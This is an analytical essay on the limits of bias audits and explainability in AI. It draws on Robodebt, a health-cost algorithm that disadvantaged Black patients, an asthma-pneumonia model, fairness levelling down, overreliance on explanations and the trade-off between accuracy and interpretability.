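In their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argue that treating bias as a technical puzzle draws attention away from whether anyone should build a system at all. Correcting the bias can even make things worse. If a facial recognition system identifies some ethnic groups poorly, improving it makes members of those groups easier for the police to track.

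Powles and Nissenbaum's worry is almost the reverse of Biecek and Samek's. They want more debate about power and the public interest, which they think a narrow concern with bias hinders. Biecek and Samek want more technical work, and they think ethical concerns, in which they include bias, already dominate. Both pairs could be right about what a bias audit leaves out, but Powles and Nissenbaum's essay is an argument about priorities and does not measure how much attention each topic gets.

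*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people skip a more basic question than bias or ethics, whether a system does its job, and that even critics of AI tend to assume it does. Research on balancing fairness against accuracy, for example, usually starts from a model that is at least useful.

According to Raji and colleagues, audits of hiring software mainly check the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for one group should be at least 80% of the rate for another. The audits rarely mention any test of whether the software picks good workers. A program that selects 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women passes, because the ratio of the two rates is 90%. A program that selected applicants at random would usually pass too, provided it selected enough of them.

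Explanations can take for granted that a system works. A rejected candidate might learn that a higher score for "enthusiasm" in a video interview would have got her the job. This explanation is useful only if the software can measure enthusiasm and enthusiasm matters for the work. If neither is true, she needs to know that the test is worthless.

To show how systems fail, Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies collected by journalists and others. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm, and sorted the failures into four types:

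- tasks that no system could do, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal;
- mistakes in design or construction, including missing safety features;
- failures that appear only after a system is in use, for example when people interact with it in unexpected ways;
- false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

One of the paper's examples is MIDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment benefit cases as fraud. One man had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

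The collection shows that many harmful failures can be explained without any difference between groups. It cannot be used to estimate what share of systems fail, because the researchers selected cases in which something had gone wrong.

### Robodebt

In Australia, a calculation simple enough to do by hand caused enormous harm. Between 2015 and 2019, a government scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), an extract from the official inquiry's final report, describes how the scheme worked.

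A computer compared the income that people had declared to the welfare agency with the income that their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the agency told the person to go online and explain. When someone did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system generally assumed that they had earned the money evenly:

assumed income per fortnight = income reported by employer ÷ fortnights in the period.

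The period was often the whole financial year, even for people who had worked for only part of it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and correctly declares no income while she claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the system averages to $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight, the system calculates that the agency overpaid her by $350 in each of 13 fortnights. It then bills her $4,550, plus a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

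Australian law based benefits on what people had earned each fortnight. Lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy had warned in 2014 that averaging earnings might not comply with the law. The data matching was also faulty. It sometimes treated two versions of an employer's name as separate firms, and so counted the same wages twice.

Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch between welfare and tax records only as a reason to investigate. Each year they reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacting each person and, if necessary, requiring the employer to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little staff time as possible, and it left people to prove that they did not owe the money. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips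 for only six months.

The agency deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off its letters to make people respond online. In trials, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the final total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or cancel $1.751 billion. In June 2026 a court approved a further $475 million in compensation.

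A bias audit could have missed all of this. If men and women were equally likely to have irregular earnings, they would have received false debts at the same rate, and comparing how often each group received a debt would have shown no gap. To compare error rates, the auditor would have had to work out what people really owed, which would have exposed the faulty formula even without comparing the groups.

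Robodebt is still poor evidence that concern with bias crowds out other questions, because officials received a specific warning about averaging and went ahead anyway. The debt notices also did not explain how the agency had calculated the debts, which is the kind of explanation that Biecek and Samek think gets too much attention. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, recalls on Austaxpolicy that when he wrote about the calculation in 2017, he thought the agency "couldn't possibly have done that". A plain sentence in each letter saying that the agency had spread the year's income evenly would have let many people spot the mistake themselves.

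### A bias audit that found a technical fault

Looking for bias can also reveal that a system is doing the wrong job. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The tool gave each patient a risk score without using race, and the hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% for its extra-care programme.

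Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the share of Black patients in the top group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

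The cause was the developers' choice to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. The tool's users treated this as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The tool therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients.

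Ordinary checks would probably have missed this fault. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed it. A faithful feature attribution would have shown which inputs raised the predicted cost, but not that cost was the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they were looking for racial bias and so compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

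Changing the outcome that a model was trained to predict greatly changed the share of Black patients in its highest-risk group. When the researchers trained models on the same data, that share was 14.1% for the model that predicted cost and 26.7% for the one that predicted chronic conditions. The tool's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

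The fault must also have harmed white patients who were ill but had received little care. Raji and colleagues list what appears to be the same tool among their examples of systems that do not work, because it put healthier patients ahead of sicker ones. Here a concern with bias led directly to better engineering because the fault affected one group much more than another, which was not necessarily true of Robodebt.

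### What policy documents ask for

Older guidelines on AI ethics support the crowding-out claim fairly well. Raji and colleagues cite a review by Anna Jobin and others, which found that few guidelines acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. Only one explicitly suggested ensuring that AI meets public expectations instead of demanding that people be able to understand it. Raji and colleagues also name exceptions, including US rules for medical software and the European Union's draft AI Act, which both dealt with performance.

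Later documents pay more attention to whether systems work. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be accurate and robust as well as transparent and open to human oversight. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a section on products that do not function as people expect. It warns that advertising may mislead buyers and that a system can pass its tests but fail in real use.

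The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites and let independent experts examine the rules behind them. It also proposed a body to audit the technical side of such systems along with their fairness, bias and ease of use. This suggests that policymakers can add technical checks without abandoning ethical ones.

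Writing down both aims does not ensure that either will be met. Carney considers how Australia would cope with another scheme like Robodebt and concludes that its workings would still be secret under the reforms made so far. Without access to the rules, outsiders could not check the calculation or its effects on different groups.

### Who uses explanations in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), however, found that engineers were the most common audience for explanations and mainly used them to check a model before release. The paper drew on interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. About 20 interviewees were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them.

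The paper summarises eight uses in areas such as lending, insurance and content moderation. The explanations went to engineers in five of them and to specialists such as loan officers in the other three. None went to the people being assessed. One firm that worked with lenders showed explanations to risk analysts and decision-makers but had not yet managed to offer them to borrowers.

The interviews suggest several reasons. Explanations often differed from what experts expected, sometimes because the model had picked up a misleading pattern. Engineers could investigate these explanations, but organisations hesitated to show them to customers. Some methods were too slow to produce explanations immediately, and others risked exposing private data.

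In *Explainability won't save AI*, published by Brookings, Jessica Newman discusses these findings and concludes that organisations in practice put engineering aims first, such as making sure a model works and improving its performance, and neglect users' understanding and the effects on society. If so, engineering aims are displacing ethical ones. Her article relies heavily on Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, so it does not independently confirm their findings. It also cites a study of 20 designers and others at IBM, who said that existing methods largely failed to give users what they wanted.

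The interviews are also several years old. Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may not represent companies in general. Carney's account suggests that in Australian government, at least, people still cannot be sure of finding out how an automated decision works.

Engineers use explanations heavily, but the tools they have are limited. Most of the data scientists who were not yet using explanations said they struggled to find out why their models performed badly. A company that detected drivers' facial expressions found heatmaps useful for spotting that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, but it could not combine them across 100 million video frames. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the method kept picking out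 the same few highly unusual drivers for every customer. Biecek and Samek may therefore be right that debugging needs better methods, even though organisations already use explanations mostly for debugging.

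## What goes wrong when a system is judged by one measure?

A system judged by a single measure can score well and still do its job badly. An accurate model can give dangerous advice about which patients to treat. Two groups can get equal results only because one of them now does worse. People who can see how a model works may catch fewer of its mistakes. Adding more measures helps, but each common way of combining them can still hide harm.

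A single measure can mislead in four main ways:

- It is only a stand-in for the goal, as when the hospital tool in the previous section predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it.
- Qualities that nobody measures get worse. A developer who looks only at the gap between two groups may not notice that both now get worse results.
- An average hides groups or cases. A model can be right 95% of the time and still be wrong about most people in a small group.
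- People change their behaviour in response to the system. A doctor who used to study every scan may look less closely once a program marks the suspicious ones.

### An accurate model that misjudged asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Hospitals would admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

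Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project had also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one of its rules assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was present in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

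In an invented example, 5% of patients with asthma died, compared with 11% of other patients, but 25% of the asthma patients would have died without intensive care. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk correctly predicts the recorded deaths. But a hospital that used this figure to decide whom to send home would send home the patients most likely to die at home.

A test on held-out patients would not expose the problem, because hospitals had given those patients the same care. Correcting the model would probably lower its test score. Accuracy was a stand-in for the real goal of finding out who needed to be in hospital.

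Caruana and colleagues reused one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, to compare newer models. They also tested how well the models predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using a much larger set of records. The last model in the table is an early form of the EBM.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
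| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs of inputs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The interpretable model with pairs had the highest score for pneumonia and nearly the highest for return to hospital. But it had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, so it was unsafe to use without changes. Because the model was interpretable, a doctor could see the asthma term and remove it, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk.

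The researchers in the 1990s inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, because the networks were more accurate than the rules, but they never showed it. They knew several ways to correct this pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried that the networks might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

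The newer model gave some support to this worry by showing a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the old rules had missed the pattern for chest pain and a similar one for heart disease.

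Whether these patterns are faults depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. It needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose treatment.

Someone who can read the model still needs judgement to repair it. Nobody can tell from the records how many asthma patients would have died without intensive care, so a doctor has to estimate how much to raise their predicted risk. Someone also has to check each of the model's 56 terms and recognise which are wrong.

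### Closing a gap without helping anyone

A developer who aims only for equal results can reach them by making a system worse for the group it serves better, which is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients.

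The table adds invented figures to their example. In each group, 100 people will develop cancer, and the system decides whom to call for scans. The second and fourth rows show two ways to change the original system. The third row shows the second row's system with one further change.

| System | Cancers found, white patients | Cancers found, Black patients | Gap | Cancers missed | Healthy people scanned |
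|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 | 300 |
| Scan more Black patients | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 | 360 |
| Then scan fewer white patients | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 320 |
| Scan many more Black patients | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 | 540 |

Scanning more Black patients finds ten more cancers but also leads to 60 unnecessary scans. Scanning fewer white patients then closes the remaining gap, but it leaves ten white patients with undiagnosed cancer and helps no Black patients. A hospital that looked only at the gap would prefer this levelled-down system to the one that only scanned more Black patients. It would also see no difference between the levelled-down system and the last one, even though the last one misses half as many cancers.

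Levelling down often happens because developers look for the most accurate system that treats the groups equally. If a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan each count as one error, the levelled-down system makes 360 errors and the last system makes 560. Neither has a gap between the groups, so the levelled-down system looks better.

When two groups have different rates, reversing close decisions in either group lowers accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to close the gap is usually to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that this strategy is optimal when a model's probabilities are well calibrated.

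Mittelstadt and colleagues then ran two popular fairness toolkits on standard examples, testing Fairlearn on the Adult income data and IBM's AI Fairness 360 on German credit records. Both toolkits reduced the gap between men and women by improving results for one sex and worsening them for the other. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove levelling down, because the losses may have been necessary for the gains. Developers usually report only the size of the gap, so readers cannot tell whether anyone's results got worse.

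Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found that, across a range of image-recognition tasks, most of the fairness methods they tested narrowed the gap in true-positive rates but lowered the average rate for every group.

Lowering one group's results can be justified when it makes another group's gains possible. If the hospital could afford only a fixed number of scans, each scan it took from a white patient could go to a Black patient. The four public programmes discussed earlier worked this way. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept levelling down as a temporary form of protest, as when a county in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts had ruled on same-sex marriage. They argue that developers of fair models rarely offer any such justification.

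### A clear model can make large errors harder to notice

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

The model was a formula that added an amount for each feature of the apartment, including $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave almost the same predictions. Any difference in participants' answers therefore came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

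The clear model with two features did best when judged by how well people understood it, because people who saw it were better than the others at guessing what their model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the black box with eight features followed theirs, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying their model.

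The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who did not. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but their estimates were less accurate.

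Information overload seems to explain this. In the last experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note that the apartment was unusual. People also corrected the clear model better in an experiment that asked for their own estimates before they saw the model.

The participants were members of the public who were paid the same however well they did, so a trained valuer might have been more attentive. The effect was also clearest for a single, very unusual apartment. Even so, the experiments show that a model can be easier to understand while its users become worse at catching its errors, a problem that a developer who tested only understanding would miss.

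### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the system was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it more often, even a bad explanation, would have raised their accuracy. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time.

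Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the system's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw explanations, either highlighted words or short written arguments.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answers and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw its explanations were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

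The averages hid two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they often helped people when it was right but hurt them when it was wrong. Following a system's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance.

An invented example shows how the effects can cancel out. Suppose a system is right about 42 of 50 reviews, and explanations lead people to accept 97% of its right answers instead of 95%, and 50% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. On average, people gain 0.84 correct decisions by accepting more right answers and lose 0.80 by accepting more wrong ones. Their accuracy hardly changes, although they follow wrong advice a quarter more often.

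The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong, explaining its answer raised accuracy by about five points. Most people could spot the system's mistakes on these reviews unaided, which may have taught them to trust it less.

Newer experiments also give mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had risen. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. People relied on the system more, largely when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, and accuracy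 by two to four percentage points, without making people significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice.

Language models can also produce explanations that sound better than they are, because training a model to give reasons that look acceptable can make those reasons less truthful.

### What happens when people learn whether they were right

Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether the advice was correct. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Their measure is Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

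*g* = (average performance of person and AI together − average performance of whichever did better alone) ÷ standard deviation.

If scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a *g* of −0.3 means the pair scored three points lower than the better of the two did alone. Under the statistical model, each interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Experiments | Results analysed | *g* | 95% interval |
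|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair tended to do better, but there were only 24 such results and the true effect could be zero or negative. No study randomly assigned who got feedback, so something else about these studies might explain the difference.

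The figures also do not show what explanations add, because they compare the pair with the better partner rather than with the same pair without explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) makes the second comparison in a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People given advice with explanations did better than people given no advice, but only a little better than people given advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

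Bansal and colleagues told their participants after each answer whether it was right. Their result fits the re-analysis, since people and the system together did better than either alone. But showing the system's confidence worked just as well as explaining its answers. Feedback is also much harder to give outside an experiment. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

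### The argument over explanations in medicine

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods give doctors false hope. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, describes one of their examples. A system diagnosed pneumonia from an X-ray, and a heatmap highlighted a large part of one lung. The doctor could not tell whether the system had responded to a sign of disease, the outline of the heart, or a quirk of the image unrelated to the patient.

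Doctors tend to fill this gap by assuming that the system relied on the same features they would have looked for. A heatmap over the right part of the lung can therefore make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Ghassemi and colleagues made similar objections to SHAP and to LIME, another popular attribution method. They recommended thorough testing on new patients as a more direct way to make systems safe.

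Experiments with doctors suggest this criticism is partly right. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that compared advice with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. In some studies, explanations of incorrect advice lowered doctors' trust in the system, as useful explanations should.

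Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, asked 4,302 members of the public to classify written radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. This is weak evidence against Ghassemi and colleagues, whose example concerned doctors reading images. An untrained person can check a highlighted phrase more easily than a doctor can work out what a heatmap means.

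The pneumonia study gives a better reason not to rely on testing alone. Testing on more patients would have seemed to confirm that asthma lowered the risk of death, as long as their hospitals also sent people with asthma to intensive care. Researchers found the fault by reading rules and curves that were themselves the model. Ghassemi and colleagues can still be right, because they were criticising post-hoc explanations.

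### One score for many tasks

An overall score can also obscure which model is best for a particular job. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) examined this with TabArena, the tabular data benchmark described earlier, which compared 27 models on 51 datasets in June 2026.

A small invented example shows the problem. Four models have these ranks on three datasets:

| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average rank |
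|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

D has the best average, although it is not the best model on any single dataset. Someone who needs one model for many unknown tasks might sensibly pick D, but a lender with data like dataset 1 should pick A.

Tschalzev and colleagues found that the same thing could happen on TabArena. A hypothetical model that came sixth on every dataset would top the Elo table. Another that came first on slightly more than half the datasets and last on the others would miss the top ten on four of the benchmark's five overall measures. Those measures mostly reward consistency and avoiding failures.

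To see which real models an average might hide, they counted a model as uniquely best on a dataset if it made significantly fewer errors than every other model. Nine of the 27 models were uniquely best on at least one dataset. CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, was one of them, although it fell behind on many others. A neural network called RealMLP, which had ranked first when TabArena was released, was never uniquely best and was among the best on only two datasets.

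The count of nine is approximate because, as Tschalzev and colleagues acknowledge, the test can be too weak to detect a model's advantage. The repeated tests also reuse the same data, which may make some small differences look more certain than they are. Still, the EBM's modest Elo rating is not enough reason for a lender to rule it out.

### What combining measures can still hide

Weighting the measures, setting minimum requirements and listing every undominated option all avoid relying on one measure. The cancer screening example shows what each method can miss.

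With weights, the hospital might give each system a total of

healthy people scanned + 10 × cancers missed.

The original system then scores 700, scanning more Black patients scores 660, levelling down scores 720 and scanning many more Black patients scores 740. The lowest total is best, so the hospital scans more Black patients. If it counted a missed cancer as more than 18 unnecessary scans, it would scan many more Black patients. It would never level down, because the original system misses the same number of cancers with fewer scans.

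But the total does not show which patients the errors affect. A system that found all 100 cancers among white patients and 70 among Black patients, with 360 unnecessary scans, would also score 660. The hospital could add a penalty for each point of the gap, but any penalty above six would give the levelled-down system the highest score. The hospital should therefore publish the separate results along with the total.

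As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer minimum requirements, under which every group must reach an acceptable level but rates need not be equal. On the Adult data, they gradually raised the minimum share of each group that the model had to select. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. Neither group's rate fell, although accuracy dropped sharply at high minimums. These results come from the data used for training, so results for new people would follow this pattern less closely.

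A minimum protects people only up to the level it sets. If the hospital requires a system to find at least 80 cancers in each group and then chooses the one with the fewest unnecessary scans, it gets the levelled-down system. It can prevent this by also requiring that no group does worse than before. A system would then have to find at least 90 cancers among white patients and 80 among Black patients, and the hospital would choose the second system in the table. Even then, a system could meet the minimum for Black patients as a whole but perform poorly for older Black women.

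A list of undominated options leaves the final choice open, but which options appear on it depends on what the developer measured. If the hospital counts only total errors and the gap, the levelled-down system, with 360 errors and no gap, dominates both systems that miss fewer cancers, so they drop off the list as model D did in the loan example. If the hospital instead counts unnecessary scans and the cancers found in each group, all four systems stay on the list, and staff can see whom each one would help or harm.

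None of these methods can correct a fault that affects all the measures. Asthma patients had a low death rate in the pneumonia records, whatever weights or minimums the researchers might have chosen. To find the fault, someone had to know how hospitals treated people with asthma.

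## How much accuracy is an explanation worth?

How much accuracy to give up for an explanation depends on how mistakes affect people and what they could do with the explanation. A black box is easiest to defend when trials show that it leads to better results and the people affected could do little with an explanation, such as when it checks medical images for disease. Explanations matter more when people have to live by an institution's rules, as borrowers do. The public also seems more willing to put accuracy first in healthcare than elsewhere, but a majority's preference doesn't determine what an institution owes each person.

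The question arises only when a black box really is more accurate, which is less common than many people assume. Two invented cases will help to test the arguments:

- A hospital looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Among 1,000 patients who have the disease, a black box misses 50 and an interpretable system misses 80.
- A lender screens 10,000 loan applicants. A black box wrongly refuses 500 people who would repay, and an interpretable model wrongly refuses 550.

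In each case, the two systems make equally many mistakes of the other kind, such as approving people who default.

### Is the choice about knowledge or ethics?

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that developers can often settle the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability through better modelling, whereas many philosophers think that only a moral judgement can settle it. They consider a trade-off genuine only if developers cannot have both and the choice is hard because each option is better in some ways and neither is better overall.

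The first condition fails when an interpretable model predicts as well as the black box. This is most likely with tabular data, but Grote and Buchholz also describe neural networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples. One such network was nearly as accurate on breast scans as the best available models.

The second condition fails when one quality clearly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses to test by experiment, so accurate predictions are useful even though nobody fully understands how proteins fold.

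Both points are good reasons to look harder before giving anything up, but they do not always remove the ethical question. The hospital might say that the system's whole purpose is to find disease, which would make the black box the clear choice. A lender could likewise say that its system's whole purpose is to predict default, but that would mean making a moral judgement that refused applicants' need for reasons does not count.

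### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should not put explainability ahead of accuracy. His argument has four steps:

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why.
2. They are right to use such a treatment if careful trials show that it works.
3. A less accurate system harms patients, through missed disease and unnecessary tests.
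4. So where knowledge of causes is incomplete, hospitals should judge a system by how well it works in tests, even if nobody can explain it.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the disease less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine a "lethal prejudice". He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand.

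London wants regulators to limit each system to specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He does not think a high test score is enough, so developers would also have to test the system on varied patients and compare it with normal care in trials that measure patients' health. By the same reasoning, the mistake with the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk would have been using it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

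London's argument works well in the eye case. Choosing the interpretable system would mean missing 30 more patients in every 1,000 with the disease, some of whom might lose their sight. Few of them could use an explanation of how the system analysed the photograph.

The argument is weaker in the credit case. Fifty more wrongful refusals are a real harm, but a lender's interests can conflict with an applicant's, whereas the hospital and its patients both want the right diagnosis. The lender may choose the model that earns it the most money. It would also struggle to run the kind of trial London wants, because it would have to lend to some of the people it meant to refuse.

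### Treatments, decisions and the people who use the system

Buijsman (2023) objects in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that London's comparison with treatments is misleading. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she can explain why she prescribed it by pointing to the patient's symptoms and trial results. A diagnostic system replaces some of the doctor's reasoning, not the drug. Success in trials is also a reason to accept the system's diagnosis, but it is the same reason for every patient, so it does not help anyone spot the patient for whom the system is wrong.

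*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) challenges London on his own terms, arguing that patients benefit from accurate final decisions, which an accurate system does not guarantee. In one experiment the paper cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the system. In another, 181 recruiters judged job candidates less well with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. Those with the more accurate system put in less effort.

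These results are a good reason to test doctors and systems together, but they do not show that explanations would help. Buijsman accepts that common explanation methods have made little difference to people's decisions. In a few studies, explanations designed to make a system's answers easier to check did reduce overreliance.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) also defends interpretable systems, since a more accurate black box may bring patients little benefit if doctors refuse to use it or misread its output. The trials London wants would detect much of this, because they measure patients' health and not just the system's accuracy.

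### Putting a price on corrected mistakes

Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes after a decision. This suggests a rough way to compare an explanation with a loss of accuracy:

mistakes that remain = mistakes made × (1 − share corrected).

The table applies this to the two cases, with invented figures for the share corrected.

| Case | System | Mistakes made | Share corrected | Mistakes that remain |
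|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Black box | 500 | 5% | 475 |
| Credit | Interpretable | 550 | 20% | 440 |
| Eye disease | Black box | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| Eye disease | Interpretable | 80 | 20% | 64 |

In the credit case, the interpretable model makes more mistakes than the black box, but fewer go uncorrected. It would do better than the black box as long as people corrected more than about 14% of its mistakes. In the eye case, doctors would have to correct more than about 44%.

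One reason to expect more corrections in credit is that a refused applicant knows she was refused and may notice that a stated reason is false, such as a missed payment that she actually made. A patient whose disease the system missed has received good news and has no reason to object, so someone else would have to look at the photograph again to find the error.

A lender would need to measure its own rate of corrections and check that successful appeals do not lead it to approve too many people who default. It should also test whether a post-hoc explanation of the black box would lead to as many corrections, because if so, the lender could keep the black box's extra accuracy.

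### The right to understand and contest the rules

The calculation treats explanations only as a way to get better results. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that institutions owe people explanations for another reason:

1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to make their interests known to decision-makers, plan around the rules and challenge mistakes.
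2. Powerful institutions that people cannot avoid are fair and legitimate only if people can do these things.
3. Opaque decisions threaten this ability, and people need explanations to protect it.
4. Institutions can provide those explanations at a tolerable cost.

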